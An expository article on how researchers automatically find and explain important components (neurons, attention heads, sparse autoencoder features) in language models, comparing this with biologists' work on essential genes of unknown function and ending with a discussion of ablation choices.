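# Automated discovery of unexplained important components in neural networks

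## Network components and how they are explained automatically

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program performs well. People don't write the rules that the trained network follows, and mostly don't know what they are. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover these rules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposal. Researchers have automated enough of this work to go through thousands of parts in one run.

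A component is any internal part of a network that researchers can single out and intervene on. A screen applies the same intervention and the same measurement to every component of a chosen kind. Suppose a team has screened a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues. The output is a table with one row per component, and a few (invented) rows might look like this:

| Component | Rise in prediction error when removed | What it does |
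|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1,204, layer 6 | 0.1% | active on years in dates |
| Attention head 3, layer 9 | 2.3% | copies names from earlier in the text |
| Feature 88,310, layer 12 | 0.0% | |
| Feature 41,977, layer 12 | 3.1% | |

Feature 88,310 has no explanation, but few people would worry about it. Feature 41,977 is an important unexplained component because the model gets noticeably worse without it and its entry in the last column is blank. Judging what that blank means requires knowing what the rows represent and how the entries are produced.

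### Layers, attention heads and neurons

Current language models are mostly transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the running vector, computing something, and adding its result back in. The paper calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

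Each layer has two halves. The first consists of attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. For the token at position $i$, a head computes

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the running vector at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ settle which positions the head draws on. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it picks up there and what it writes at the destination. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream, which is convenient for screening: a researcher can delete one head's contribution and leave its neighbours' alone.

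The second half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the running vector at a single position and passes it through a function that, in the simplest version, returns zero for any negative sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

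### Why one neuron may respond to several things

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an image classifier that is active on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads can be polysemantic too.

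The usual explanation for neurons that are active on many unrelated inputs is superposition, meaning that a network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to compress a list of properties into a shorter vector and then recover the list. With five properties, two dimensions and every property usually present, the network kept the two most important properties and dropped the other three. When the properties became rare, it stored more than two, each in its own direction, but the directions were no longer all at right angles to each other. This causes interference, since the presence of one property also looks like a faint trace of several others. Rare properties seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. A neuron that contributes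 to many of these directions will be active on many unrelated inputs.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several unrelated contexts. Bricken and colleagues consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for just one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it is on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Because training reduces loss, it favours the neuron that responds to two contexts here, even without superposition.

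### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful units are directions, and directions need not line up with neurons, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler model that learns them from records of the first model's activity. It rewrites an activity vector $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each feature consists of a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i(x)$, a nonnegative number that gives the feature's strength at this token. The vector $b$ is constant. The last term, $\varepsilon(x)$, is the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activity that the features don't reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues write the formula with an approximation sign and no error term, but it is better to include the error because it is activity that the network still uses.

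The autoencoder computes the strengths as $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b)+b_e)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimises

$$\lVert \varepsilon(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, so most features stay at zero on any given token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to reconstruction accuracy. Later designs achieve sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the $K$ largest strengths or setting those below a learned threshold to zero.

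There are usually far more features than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Its autoencoders have up to a million features, of which 10 to 150 are meant to be active at a time. It also includes transcoders, which reconstruct an MLP layer's output from its input, so their features represent steps in a computation rather than a state.

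When the method works, a feature can be very specific. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one labelled "Byzantine Empire", which is active on English sentences about Constantinople and on French and Spanish sentences about the eastern Roman empire. Training the autoencoder produces only a direction and a column of numbers for each feature, so a person or a program has to examine them and write the label.

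### Filling in the two columns

The values in the importance column come from ablation. The researcher removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average, and then runs the rest of the network. The component's importance is how much a specified measure changes as a result. This importance can depend a lot on which replacement the researcher picks.

Most projects describe components using a loop in which language models both write the descriptions and score them. Researchers first run the network over a large body of text and record the component's activation at every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses 10 million tokens. Features that never activate in the sample can't be described. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features, this was true of about 15% of the features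 in an average layer. The figure fell to 1% on a text collection closer to the autoencoder's training data.

Next, a language model, called the explainer, receives passages on which the component was active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description of what they share. Paulo and colleagues show it 40 passages of 32 tokens each. For one feature, these included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described the shared pattern as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. The explainer tends to write a clear but overly narrow description if it sees only the strongest examples, and its description can become too broad if the examples cover the whole range of strengths.

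Then comes the test. Another model, the simulator, gets the description and some text, but not the real activations, and predicts how active the component will be at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted values $p$ and true values $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)(t_k-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (t_k-\bar t)^2}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true values, and a useless description should score 0.

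Take an invented feature that is active on the word "pounds" whenever a number comes before it. The explainer happens to see "a trout of six pounds", "lost twenty pounds over the winter" and "lifting ninety pounds", and writes: *units of weight*. The test sentence is "The parcel weighed nine pounds and cost nine pounds." Working from the description, the simulator predicts 10 for the first "pounds" and 0 for the other eight words, including the second "pounds", which is money. The true activations are 8 on the first "pounds", 6 on the second and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is 0.77. Suppose the explainer now sees its miss and changes the description to *the word "pounds" after a number*. The simulator predicts 10 in both places, and the score rises to 0.99. Had the explainer written *parcels*, the score would have been −0.19. (A real run uses many passages, and a careful team would score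 the revised description on fresh ones.)

Predicting a value for every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the component. In fuzzing, it reads passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. The two tests can give different results. The explanation *units of weight* would pass detection on the parcel sentence, because the sentence mentions a weight and activates the feature, but a fuzzing question that marked the second "pounds" would reveal the mistake.

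These methods describe a component by the inputs that activate it, but some components are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported in 2024 on a feature that was active on a mix of function words and punctuation, in which the explainer found no real pattern. The feature made tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. A blank in the last column may therefore mean only that the explainer was given the component's inputs when it needed the outputs. *ADAG* (2026) uses two explainers for this reason, one for the text that activates a neuron and one for the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

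### Where the loop came from

The loop goes back to OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* in May 2023. They used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to explain and simulate all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Correlation was the economical choice even then. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that the project's preferred measure was an ablation score, which replaces the neuron's true activations with the simulator's predictions and checks how far the model's output moves:

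$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D(\text{output with predicted activations},\ \text{true output})\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D(\text{output with the neuron's mean activation},\ \text{true output})\right]}$$

Here $D$ is a distance between two sets of next-token probabilities. The score is 1 if the description is good enough to stand in for the neuron, and 0 if it does no better than the neuron's average. Scoring every neuron this way took too much compute, and correlation tracked the score reasonably well, so the project mostly reported correlations. The researchers also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, in case GPT-4 was writing text that another copy of GPT-4 could use but people could not.

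Just over 1,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the project that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. In a side experiment that now looks prescient, the team started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit its description better. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The experiment came five months before Bricken and colleagues published their autoencoder features.

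OpenAI also acknowledged that an explanation can score well without showing what the neuron does. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the same description of its inputs would fit either function.

The 2023 figures are out of date. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on the language model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The same year, Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. Paulo and colleagues found that autoencoder features scored well above neurons. Scoring descriptions now costs more than writing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), a run over 540 features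 cost about $50, of which $45 went on scoring.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, still call the explain-then-score pipeline standard. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature a simulation score between −1 and 1, much as OpenAI did, but van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, show that such scores shift with choices like which text the researchers sample. Newer systems mainly add rounds of revision. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent proposes a description, writes test sentences that should and should not activate the feature, including some meant to expose flaws in the description, and runs them through the real autoencoder. A language model then criticises the result and the agent revises. By default, the agent stops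 after three rounds, or sooner if both the description reaches 80% accuracy on the tests and the agent's stated confidence reaches 85%.

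## How biologists deal with genes of unknown function

Biologists also try to learn both how important a gene is and what it does. A gene is a stretch of DNA, usually one that carries the instructions for building a protein. Researchers can disable a gene and measure what happens to the organism without knowing what the protein does, so they often learn that a gene is important before they learn why. Researchers in functional genomics do this for hundreds or thousands of genes at a time, and they have found many that organisms need but nobody can explain.

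### A cell with as few genes as possible

The best-known examples of genes of unknown function are in a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) built to have as few genes as possible. They started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which infects goats and other ruminants, and made a synthetic copy of its genome with 901 genes. Then they tried to design a smaller genome from what biologists knew about gene functions. According to Science News' *Scientists build minimum-genome bacterium*, Craig Venter told reporters that "every one of our designs failed", because the team had left out genes of unknown function.

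The team then used transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves at random places in a genome and usually break the gene they land in. A cell that needs the broken gene dies or grows more slowly, so genes with no insertions in the surviving cells are probably ones the cells need. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that after four rounds, 240 genes had no insertions, 432 had many, and breaking any of the other 229 slowed growth to some degree.

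The cell this work produced, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Strychalski, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2016) reported that 149 of them, or 31.5%, had unknown functions. *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* divides these into 84 "generic" genes, about which researchers knew something general (for example, that the protein binds DNA or sits in the cell membrane), and 65 about which they didn't know even that much.

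Biologists have since reduced the number, but by how much depends on what counts as explaining a gene. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* reports presumed functions for 66 of the 149, all from computational methods. Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019), in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, counted 91 genes of unclear function, 30 of them essential, in a slightly larger successor, JCVI-syn3A. In April 2021 John Glass of JCVI put the number still unknown at 85 to 100, according to BioWorld's *Seven mostly unknown genes bring order to minimal genome cell division*. The latest attempt, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, August 2026), started with the 56 proteins whose labels were still completely uninformative after the first analyses in 2016. It found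 similarities to known proteins for 16, leaving 40 without a lead of this kind.

Resemblance to a known protein may not explain much, either. One of the 16, MMSYN1_0281, looks like a bacterial toxin, but it has different amino acids at all four positions the toxin needs for its chemistry. The minimal cell needs this protein even though it lives in a rich broth with no competing microbes to poison.

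The importance column can also be wrong. Breaking one gene can disturb the genes next to it, so a gene may look essential when the cell needs its neighbour instead. Mushegian and colleagues think this could explain why some of the toxin-like genes look essential, though not MMSYN1_0281. Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. As Breuer and colleagues explain, if two genes do the same job, a cell can survive losing either one but not both. Testing one gene at a time would mark both as dispensable.

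### Every count of unknown genes depends on a rule

Unknown genes have been hard to count even in *Escherichia coli*, probably the best-studied bacterium. *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes* (Ghatak, King and colleagues, 2019) counts a gene as known only if experiments show how it affects the organism. For a gene that regulates other genes, this means knowing which ones it regulates and whether it turns each of them up or down. A gene that the cell can't divide without still counts as unknown if nobody knows why the cell needs it.

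To apply the rule, they wrote a program that searched four databases for telltale words such as "hypothetical" and "assay", and they read up on 334 genes themselves that the program couldn't classify. They counted 1,600 of the 4,623 genes (34.6%) as unknown. The databases contained no information on 111 of those.

In 2024 Moore, Caspi and colleagues, in *Revisiting the y-ome of Escherichia coli*, brought the number down to 738. Most of the drop came from a new category, "partially characterized", which took in about half of the genes on the earlier list. Counts from other groups, which Ghatak and colleagues review, differ just as widely:

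| What makes an *E. coli* gene unknown | Number |
|---|---|
| No experimental evidence for the biological process it takes part in (Kim and colleagues, 2015) | about 2,000 |
| No experimental evidence of how it affects the organism (Ghatak and colleagues) | 1,600 |
| A name starting with "y", no known pathway and no firm description (Hu and colleagues, 2009) | 1,431 |
| Not even partially characterized (Moore and colleagues) | 738 |
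| No function even predicted (the COMBREX database) | 63 |

Biologists used to give *E. coli* genes of unknown function names that began with "y", and they didn't always rename a gene once they had worked out what it did. By 2019, 173 genes with "y" names were well understood, and 462 genes of unknown function had names that didn't begin with "y".

Fission yeast seems to be better understood. *PomBase in 2026* (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) describes the main database for this organism, which listed 616 of 5,058 protein-coding genes (12%) as unknown in December 2025. Genes in PomBase have annotations, which are recorded statements of what a gene does, with the evidence. PomBase has two curators and needs a rule that a program can apply, so it counts a gene as unknown if no annotation links it to any of a set of broad terms for biological processes in the cell.

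But PomBase accepts annotations that curators have inferred from related genes in other species. Researchers have published roles based on experiments in fission yeast itself for only 2,732 of its genes. Counting only those genes as known would raise the unknown share from 12% to 46%, so the gap between 12% for yeast and 35% for *E. coli* is very weak evidence of which organism biologists understand better.

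### Grading the evidence

PomBase takes its terms from the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what gene products do, where in the cell they do it and which processes they contribute to. Each annotation has an evidence code. *Expansion of the functional genomics GRACE library*, on the fungus *Candida albicans*, uses these codes to separate genes studied experimentally from genes with only a putative function, guessed from a related gene or from parts of the protein.

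Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, went a step further and turned the codes into a score. Their Unknome database ranks proteins by how little biologists know about them. Every code has a default weight, which users can change:

| Code | Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| IC | inferred by a curator | 1.0 |
| TAS | traceable statement by an author | 0.9 |
| IDA | direct assay | 0.8 |
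| IMP | what happens in a mutant | 0.8 |
| ISS | similar sequence or structure | 0.5 |
| IEA | electronic annotation, with no human check | 0 |
| ND | no biological data available | 0 |

A protein's knownness is the sum of the weights of its annotations. The database then groups each protein with its relatives in humans and 11 other species, and gives the whole group the score of its best-known member:

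$$K(\text{group}) = \max_{p\,\in\,\text{group}}\ \sum_{a\,\in\,\text{annotations of }p} w(a)$$

If a mouse protein has one direct assay and two annotations inferred from similarity, it scores 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.8, and so does its human relative, even if nobody has studied the human protein.

Curators use the ND code when they have looked for data on a gene and found none. This counts the same as no annotation, so the score loses the useful distinction between genes that someone has looked into without success and genes that nobody has looked into. EcoCyc, an *E. coli* database, preserves this distinction. Ghatak and colleagues cite its entry for the gene *ybiU*, which records that a literature search on 23 February 2017 found nothing, so readers can tell how old the search is.

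Knownness also measures how much biologists have written about a protein, which can be a lot even when they can't explain what it does. Huntingtin, the protein behind Huntington's disease, has annotations for transcription, transport, mitochondrial function and more because many groups have made preliminary suggestions, but its precise role in the cell is still uncertain. Rocha and colleagues say these annotations are why the fly version of the gene wasn't in their experiment.

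### Silencing 260 unknown genes in flies

The experiment was meant to test whether researchers are right to neglect poorly understood genes. Rocha and colleagues looked for genes that scored 1.0 or less, that both humans and fruit flies have, and that appear in at least 80% of the available animal genomes. Flies have 629 such genes, and a library of ready-made fly stocks covered 358 of them. In each stock, the researchers could switch on RNA interference (RNAi), which reduces a gene's activity by destroying the messenger RNA copied from it.

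First they silenced each gene throughout the body. In 162 of the 358 stocks, all or almost all of the flies failed to develop into normal adults. Other researchers then reported that in some of the library's stocks, the DNA that produces the RNAi sits at a spot in the genome where switching it on harms the fly, whatever gene it targets. The team found and discarded 98 stocks with this problem, all but one of which had looked lethal. Silencing was lethal or nearly so for 62 of the remaining 260 genes (24%), compared with 45% before the correction.

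The team tested the other 198 genes for effects on seven traits: male fertility, female fertility, wing growth, the clumping of a faulty protein in the eye, survival without amino acids, survival on the poison paraquat, and climbing speed. They chose measurements that earlier fly screens had mostly skipped, reasoning that genes with obvious effects would already have been found. A gene counted as a hit if its result fell significantly outside the range of most of the others, after a correction for testing many genes at once. There were 59 hits, which brought the total number of genes with some effect to 121 of the 260, or 47%.

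Silencing a gene sometimes helped the flies. They survived longer without amino acids when any one of eight genes was silenced, and seven of those eight still had no known function when the study came out.

RNAi can also hit genes other than its target, so the team rechecked seven hits, which belonged to six genes, with CRISPR/Cas9, a method that breaks the gene itself. This confirmed four of the seven hits. At that rate, about 34 of the 59 hits from the seven tests would be real, but seven hand-picked hits are too few for a reliable estimate.

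Further experiments on the confirmed hits gave clues to what the genes do. Males without the gene CG6153 make normal-looking sperm, but the sperm don't build up in the organ that stores them, which suggests that they die early. The team also completely disabled CG11103, which had turned up in the wing test. The flies looked healthy, but the females' eggs failed to develop, and the embryos had too much nervous tissue and too little skin. This is the classic sign of a fault in Notch signalling, which helps determine what embryonic cells become. The researchers then disabled an uncharacterized relative of the gene and saw the same kind of fault.

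Many neglected genes matter. The study can't show whether they matter more or less often than well-studied genes, because the team screened only genes of unknown function, apart from a few controls.

### Genes that matter only in some conditions

Many of the 198 genes would have looked useless if the only test had been whether the fly survives. Biologists call a gene conditionally essential if an organism needs it in some circumstances and can do without it in others. Jinich, Zaveri and colleagues (2025), in *The Mycobacterium tuberculosis Transposon Sequencing Database (MtbTnDB)*, collected 158 transposon screens of the tuberculosis bacterium, covering different nutrients, antibiotics, low oxygen, acid and infections in mice. Each screen compares a population of mutants in one condition with a control population. A gene counts as conditionally essential if the adjusted p-value is at most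 0.05 and

$$\left|\log_2\frac{\text{insertions in the experiment}+1}{\text{insertions in the control}+1}\right|\ \ge\ 1$$

In other words, the number of insertions in the gene has to halve or double. (Doubling means that the bacteria do better without the gene, so "essential" is an odd word for it.)

In the screens that the team could reanalyse, 2,285 of the bacterium's genes never passed this test, but some of them are still important. The bacterium needs at least 359 of them, or grows poorly without them, even in standard laboratory culture. The control population contains few mutants in these genes, so a new condition can't reduce their number much further. Others may matter in a condition that nobody has tried.

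Biologists can also use the database to choose the conditions in which to study an unexplained gene. If bacteria without a certain gene grow badly only when cholesterol is their main food, a biologist would grow the mutant on cholesterol and look for the gene's function in the breakdown of cholesterol. Many genes could be studied this way. In each of ten screens, more than 50 of the conditionally essential genes were in the most poorly annotated class.

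Vaccaro, Mengoni and Fagorzi (2026), in *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?*, suspect that many microbial genes have no known function because laboratories grow one species at a time in simple media. When researchers exposed the soil fungus *Trichoderma* to different strains of a bacterium, up to 90% of the genes that changed their activity had no assigned function. That is a good reason to test those genes in encounters with bacteria, though it doesn't prove that they handle such encounters. Laboratory conditions can't be the only reason genes remain uncharacterized, because *Comparative analysis of gene importance in Escherichia coli across growth conditions* found 14 uncharacterized genes among those that were important in all three of the ordinary growth media it compared.

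Results from different screens can be hard to compare. Jinich and colleagues noticed that the results from one mouse study formed their own cluster. The study used the same strain of mice, from the same vendor, and the same library of mutants as another study in the database, but the number of bacteria in the mice at the same point after infection differed nearly tenfold between the two studies. The differences in the genes' results probably came from how the experiments were run.

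### Guessing from a gene's associates

If two genes matter in the same conditions, they may be parts of the same process. Jinich and colleagues profiled each gene by its results across 147 screens and found that genes close together in the genome have more similar profiles than random pairs. This is expected, since bacterial genes for the same job often sit side by side. Groups of genes with similar profiles also tended to share functional categories.

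The profiles were less useful for predicting the function of a particular gene. A classifier sorted genes into eight broad categories, and for three of these it scored between 0.69 and 0.86. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of a category above a random non-member, so guessing would give 0.5. One of the three categories consists of mobile pieces of DNA and viral genes. Many of these have matching profiles because their DNA sequences are identical, which probably inflates the classifier's score. The paper describes the classifier's accuracy as limited.

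Inferring a gene's function from its location in the genome has had more striking successes. In bacteria, the genes that defend against viruses are often close together. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how researchers searched these "defence islands" for genes of unknown function, tested them, and found many new antiviral systems.

Biologists can also start from a function and look for the gene. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, proposed approaching the minimal cell as an engineer would, by asking what such a cell must be able to do. PomBase lists activities that fission yeast carries out, or should carry out, for which nobody has identified the gene. One is an enzyme activity that biologists detected more than 40 years ago.

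### How ignorance gets hidden

Guesses of this kind end up in databases, where other researchers use them to make further guesses. The human gene TMEM115 and its fly counterpart have an annotation as a protease, an enzyme that cuts proteins, because their sequence distantly resembles that of a known family of proteases. But they lack the parts that do the cutting. Rocha and colleagues conclude that the only thing anyone can currently say about the fly gene's function is that it almost certainly isn't a protease. (It was also one of the eight genes whose silencing helped flies to survive without amino acids.)

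Automated methods copy annotations between similar genes in different species. They are much better at adding annotations than at removing wrong ones, which takes a person's time. A bad guess about one gene can therefore spread to its relatives in several databases, where the copies of the annotation seem to support each other. Resemblance also led to a doubtful label in the minimal cell, where an earlier prediction method had called one protein a putative membrane protease. Mushegian and colleagues found the same resemblance, but the protein lacked the part that such enzymes need to work.

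Databases can also overstate how many genes have functions unknown to biologists. Vaccaro and colleagues use the term "false unknowns" for genes whose function has already been established but is missing from a particular genome's annotation. An unfamiliar sequence may also have a known function, because, as *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells* points out, functions can stay the same across species while the sequences that carry them out differ.

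Genes of unknown function get little attention. Rocha and colleagues found that the genes best known in 2010 attracted the most publications in the following years. Reviewers and funders like to see earlier evidence that a gene matters, and laboratories already have antibodies and other tools for studying well-known genes. The paper also cites evidence that junior scientists who work on neglected genes are less likely to later run their own laboratory.

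Software can make this worse. Biologists often take a list of genes that respond to some treatment and use a program to check which functions are overrepresented in it. *Defining characteristics and conservation of poorly annotated genes in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Higgins, Weisman and colleagues, 2022) explains that many of these programs drop genes that have no annotation, so they can only report functions that biologists already know about. The group's own tool for this worm, WormCat 2.0, keeps such genes in a category called "unassigned", so users can see when a treatment mostly affects unexplained genes.

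### What carries over to neural networks

All this makes genes a tempting model for the unexplained components of a neural network. How well the comparison holds depends on whether the parts have fixed boundaries and relatives, whether researchers share a catalogue of them, and how well researchers can intervene on them.

Gene boundaries are somewhat fuzzy. Ghatak and colleagues set aside 220 entries that were either broken genes or DNA that biologists had mistaken for genes. Still, different counts of *E. coli* genes give roughly the same total. Neurons and attention heads have clear boundaries because people designed them, but many respond to several unrelated things, so a single entry in the last column doesn't describe them well. Features fit a single entry better, but whoever trains the autoencoder chooses how many there are. A figure like "35% of features are unexplained" is therefore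 meaningless unless you know which autoencoder was used, as well as the rule for "unexplained" that a gene count also needs.

The reconstruction error belongs to no feature, and its closest counterpart in biology may be the DNA outside the genes. Biologists used to dismiss much of this DNA as junk, as Vaccaro and colleagues recall, and later found that some of it controls when genes are active. It would therefore be unwise to assume that the reconstruction error is junk.

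The most important resource that biologists have and network researchers lack is the evolutionary record. Biologists use it to choose which unknown genes to study. PomBase gives priority to 123 that humans and other mammals share with yeast, and the fly experiment began with genes that most animals have. Biologists also base most of their guesses about function on it. Two networks that started from different random weights have no common ancestor, so rules for ranking their components need another basis. Researchers can look for features that behave alike in both networks, and a match may well be informative, but they have to establish it by measurement.

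A model fine-tuned from an earlier one is a partial exception. It starts with the earlier model's weights, so copying the earlier model's labels is a reasonable first guess. But fine-tuning may have changed what a component does without much changing how it looks, in which case the copied label would be wrong in the same way as TMEM115's.

Guessing a neuron's function from its location also fails, at least within a layer, because neurons are numbered arbitrarily and adjacent ones are no more related than any other pair. Guessing from similar profiles can be used on neural networks, since it only requires measuring the effect of removing each component across many kinds of text. The tuberculosis results suggest treating such guesses as leads.

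Neural network features have shared catalogues only for some models. Everyone who works with Gemma 3 can use the Gemma Scope 2 features and refer to them by the same numbers, but those numbers are useless for any other model. PomBase can show how the status of its genes has changed since 2004. Few language models stay in use that long, so labels would have to accumulate much faster to be as useful. Language models can write labels fast enough, but most would be roughly equivalent to annotations with the Gene Ontology code IEA, which marks electronic annotation and gets no weight in the Unknome database. The comparison is a little unfair because many feature labels come with a score from a test on real text. This is a good reason to store the score and the type of test with the label.

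Researchers can intervene on neural networks more easily and precisely than on organisms. For the stress tests, Rocha and colleagues needed at least 200 flies per gene. RNAi reduces a gene's activity by an uncertain amount and sometimes hits the wrong gene, and nearly 100 of their fly stocks were misleading for a reason unrelated to the genes under study. In a network, a researcher can remove exactly one attention head's contribution, run the same text, and then restore the head. Repeating the experiment the next day gives the same result, apart from rounding. Networks are also easier to test under many conditions. The tuberculosis screens came from more than 20 publications, whereas one team can rerun a network on hundreds of text collections.

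Testing for redundancy by removing components in combination is also easier in a network than in a cell, but still difficult. The 473 genes of the minimal cell form 111,628 pairs, while a million features form about 500 billion, so researchers still have to choose which pairs to test.

The results of an exact intervention still need interpretation. A transposon can harm a neighbouring gene, and removing a component can likewise disrupt later layers that have never had to work without it. Biologists can also check whether an organism survives without a gene, but a network without one of its attention heads still produces a probability for every possible next token. Researchers therefore have to decide which change in the output matters and how large it must be.

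The practices that carry over best depend on neither evolution nor fixed boundaries. Researchers can confirm a hit with a different kind of intervention, keep unexplained components in every analysis, and record when someone last looked for an explanation and failed. They can also adapt PomBase's list of missing activities by listing the things a model can evidently do for which nobody has found the components.

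## What makes a component important

The importance score that an ablation gives depends on the component, the replacement value, the inputs and the measure:

$$I(c, v, D, L)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,L(M_{c\leftarrow v},\,x)-L(M,\,x)\,\big]$$

Here $M$ is the network, $c$ is the component, $v$ is what replaces it, $D$ is the collection of inputs, and $L$ is the measure, where higher is worse. The score is an average over the inputs.

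*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) illustrates how much a component's apparent importance depends on the measure and the inputs. In the task, which interpretability researchers have studied for years, GPT-2 small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity and removed fifteen features, each of which was strongly active when a particular name was the answer. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by about 10%, from 3.71 to 3.33 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). But the right name still scored higher on 98% of prompts, so anyone who counted correct answers would conclude that the features hardly matter. Munigety then reworded the prompts, using phrases like "it was John who handed a drink to". The features were nearly as active as before,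 but removing one now caused an average drop of 0.42 logits instead of 0.89.

The researcher also has to decide whether to compare the network's output after removing a component with the correct answers or with the intact network's output. Removing a component sometimes improves the answers. The first comparison then gives the component negative importance, while the second shows only that the output changed. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the intact network's output, which makes sense if the aim is to explain the network as it is, including its mistakes.

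### What to put in a component's place

An ablation has to replace a component's output with some other value, because no neutral value means "this component is absent". The usual choices are zero, the component's average output, and its output on another input picked at random.

Suppose half the texts are in French and half are in English, and a component writes 11 for French and 9 for English. A later layer subtracts 10 and uses the sign of the result.

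| Replacement | Value written | Later layer's result | What the ablation can create artificially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | a value far outside the normal range |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | a value halfway between two real ones, which never occurs |
| Resampled | 9 or 11 | −1 or +1 | the wrong language on half the texts |

Mean ablation comes closest to removing the information here. Zero ablation may break the network simply because −10 is ten times larger in magnitude than anything the later layer normally gets. Resampling gives the network wrong information about the language on half the texts, which can be worse than giving it none.

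If all the texts are French, the mean and every resampled value are 11, so neither ablation changes anything. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, these methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. That is useful for studying names without disturbing general grammar, but a component that the network needs on every one of those inputs can score zero.

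Li and Janson distinguish between deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the harm from inserting misleading or inconsistent information. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[L(M_{c\leftarrow a},\,x)\big]$$

Replacing a component's output with a constant deletes all the information it carried about the input. The expected damage from a random replacement that doesn't depend on the input is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing, not deletion.

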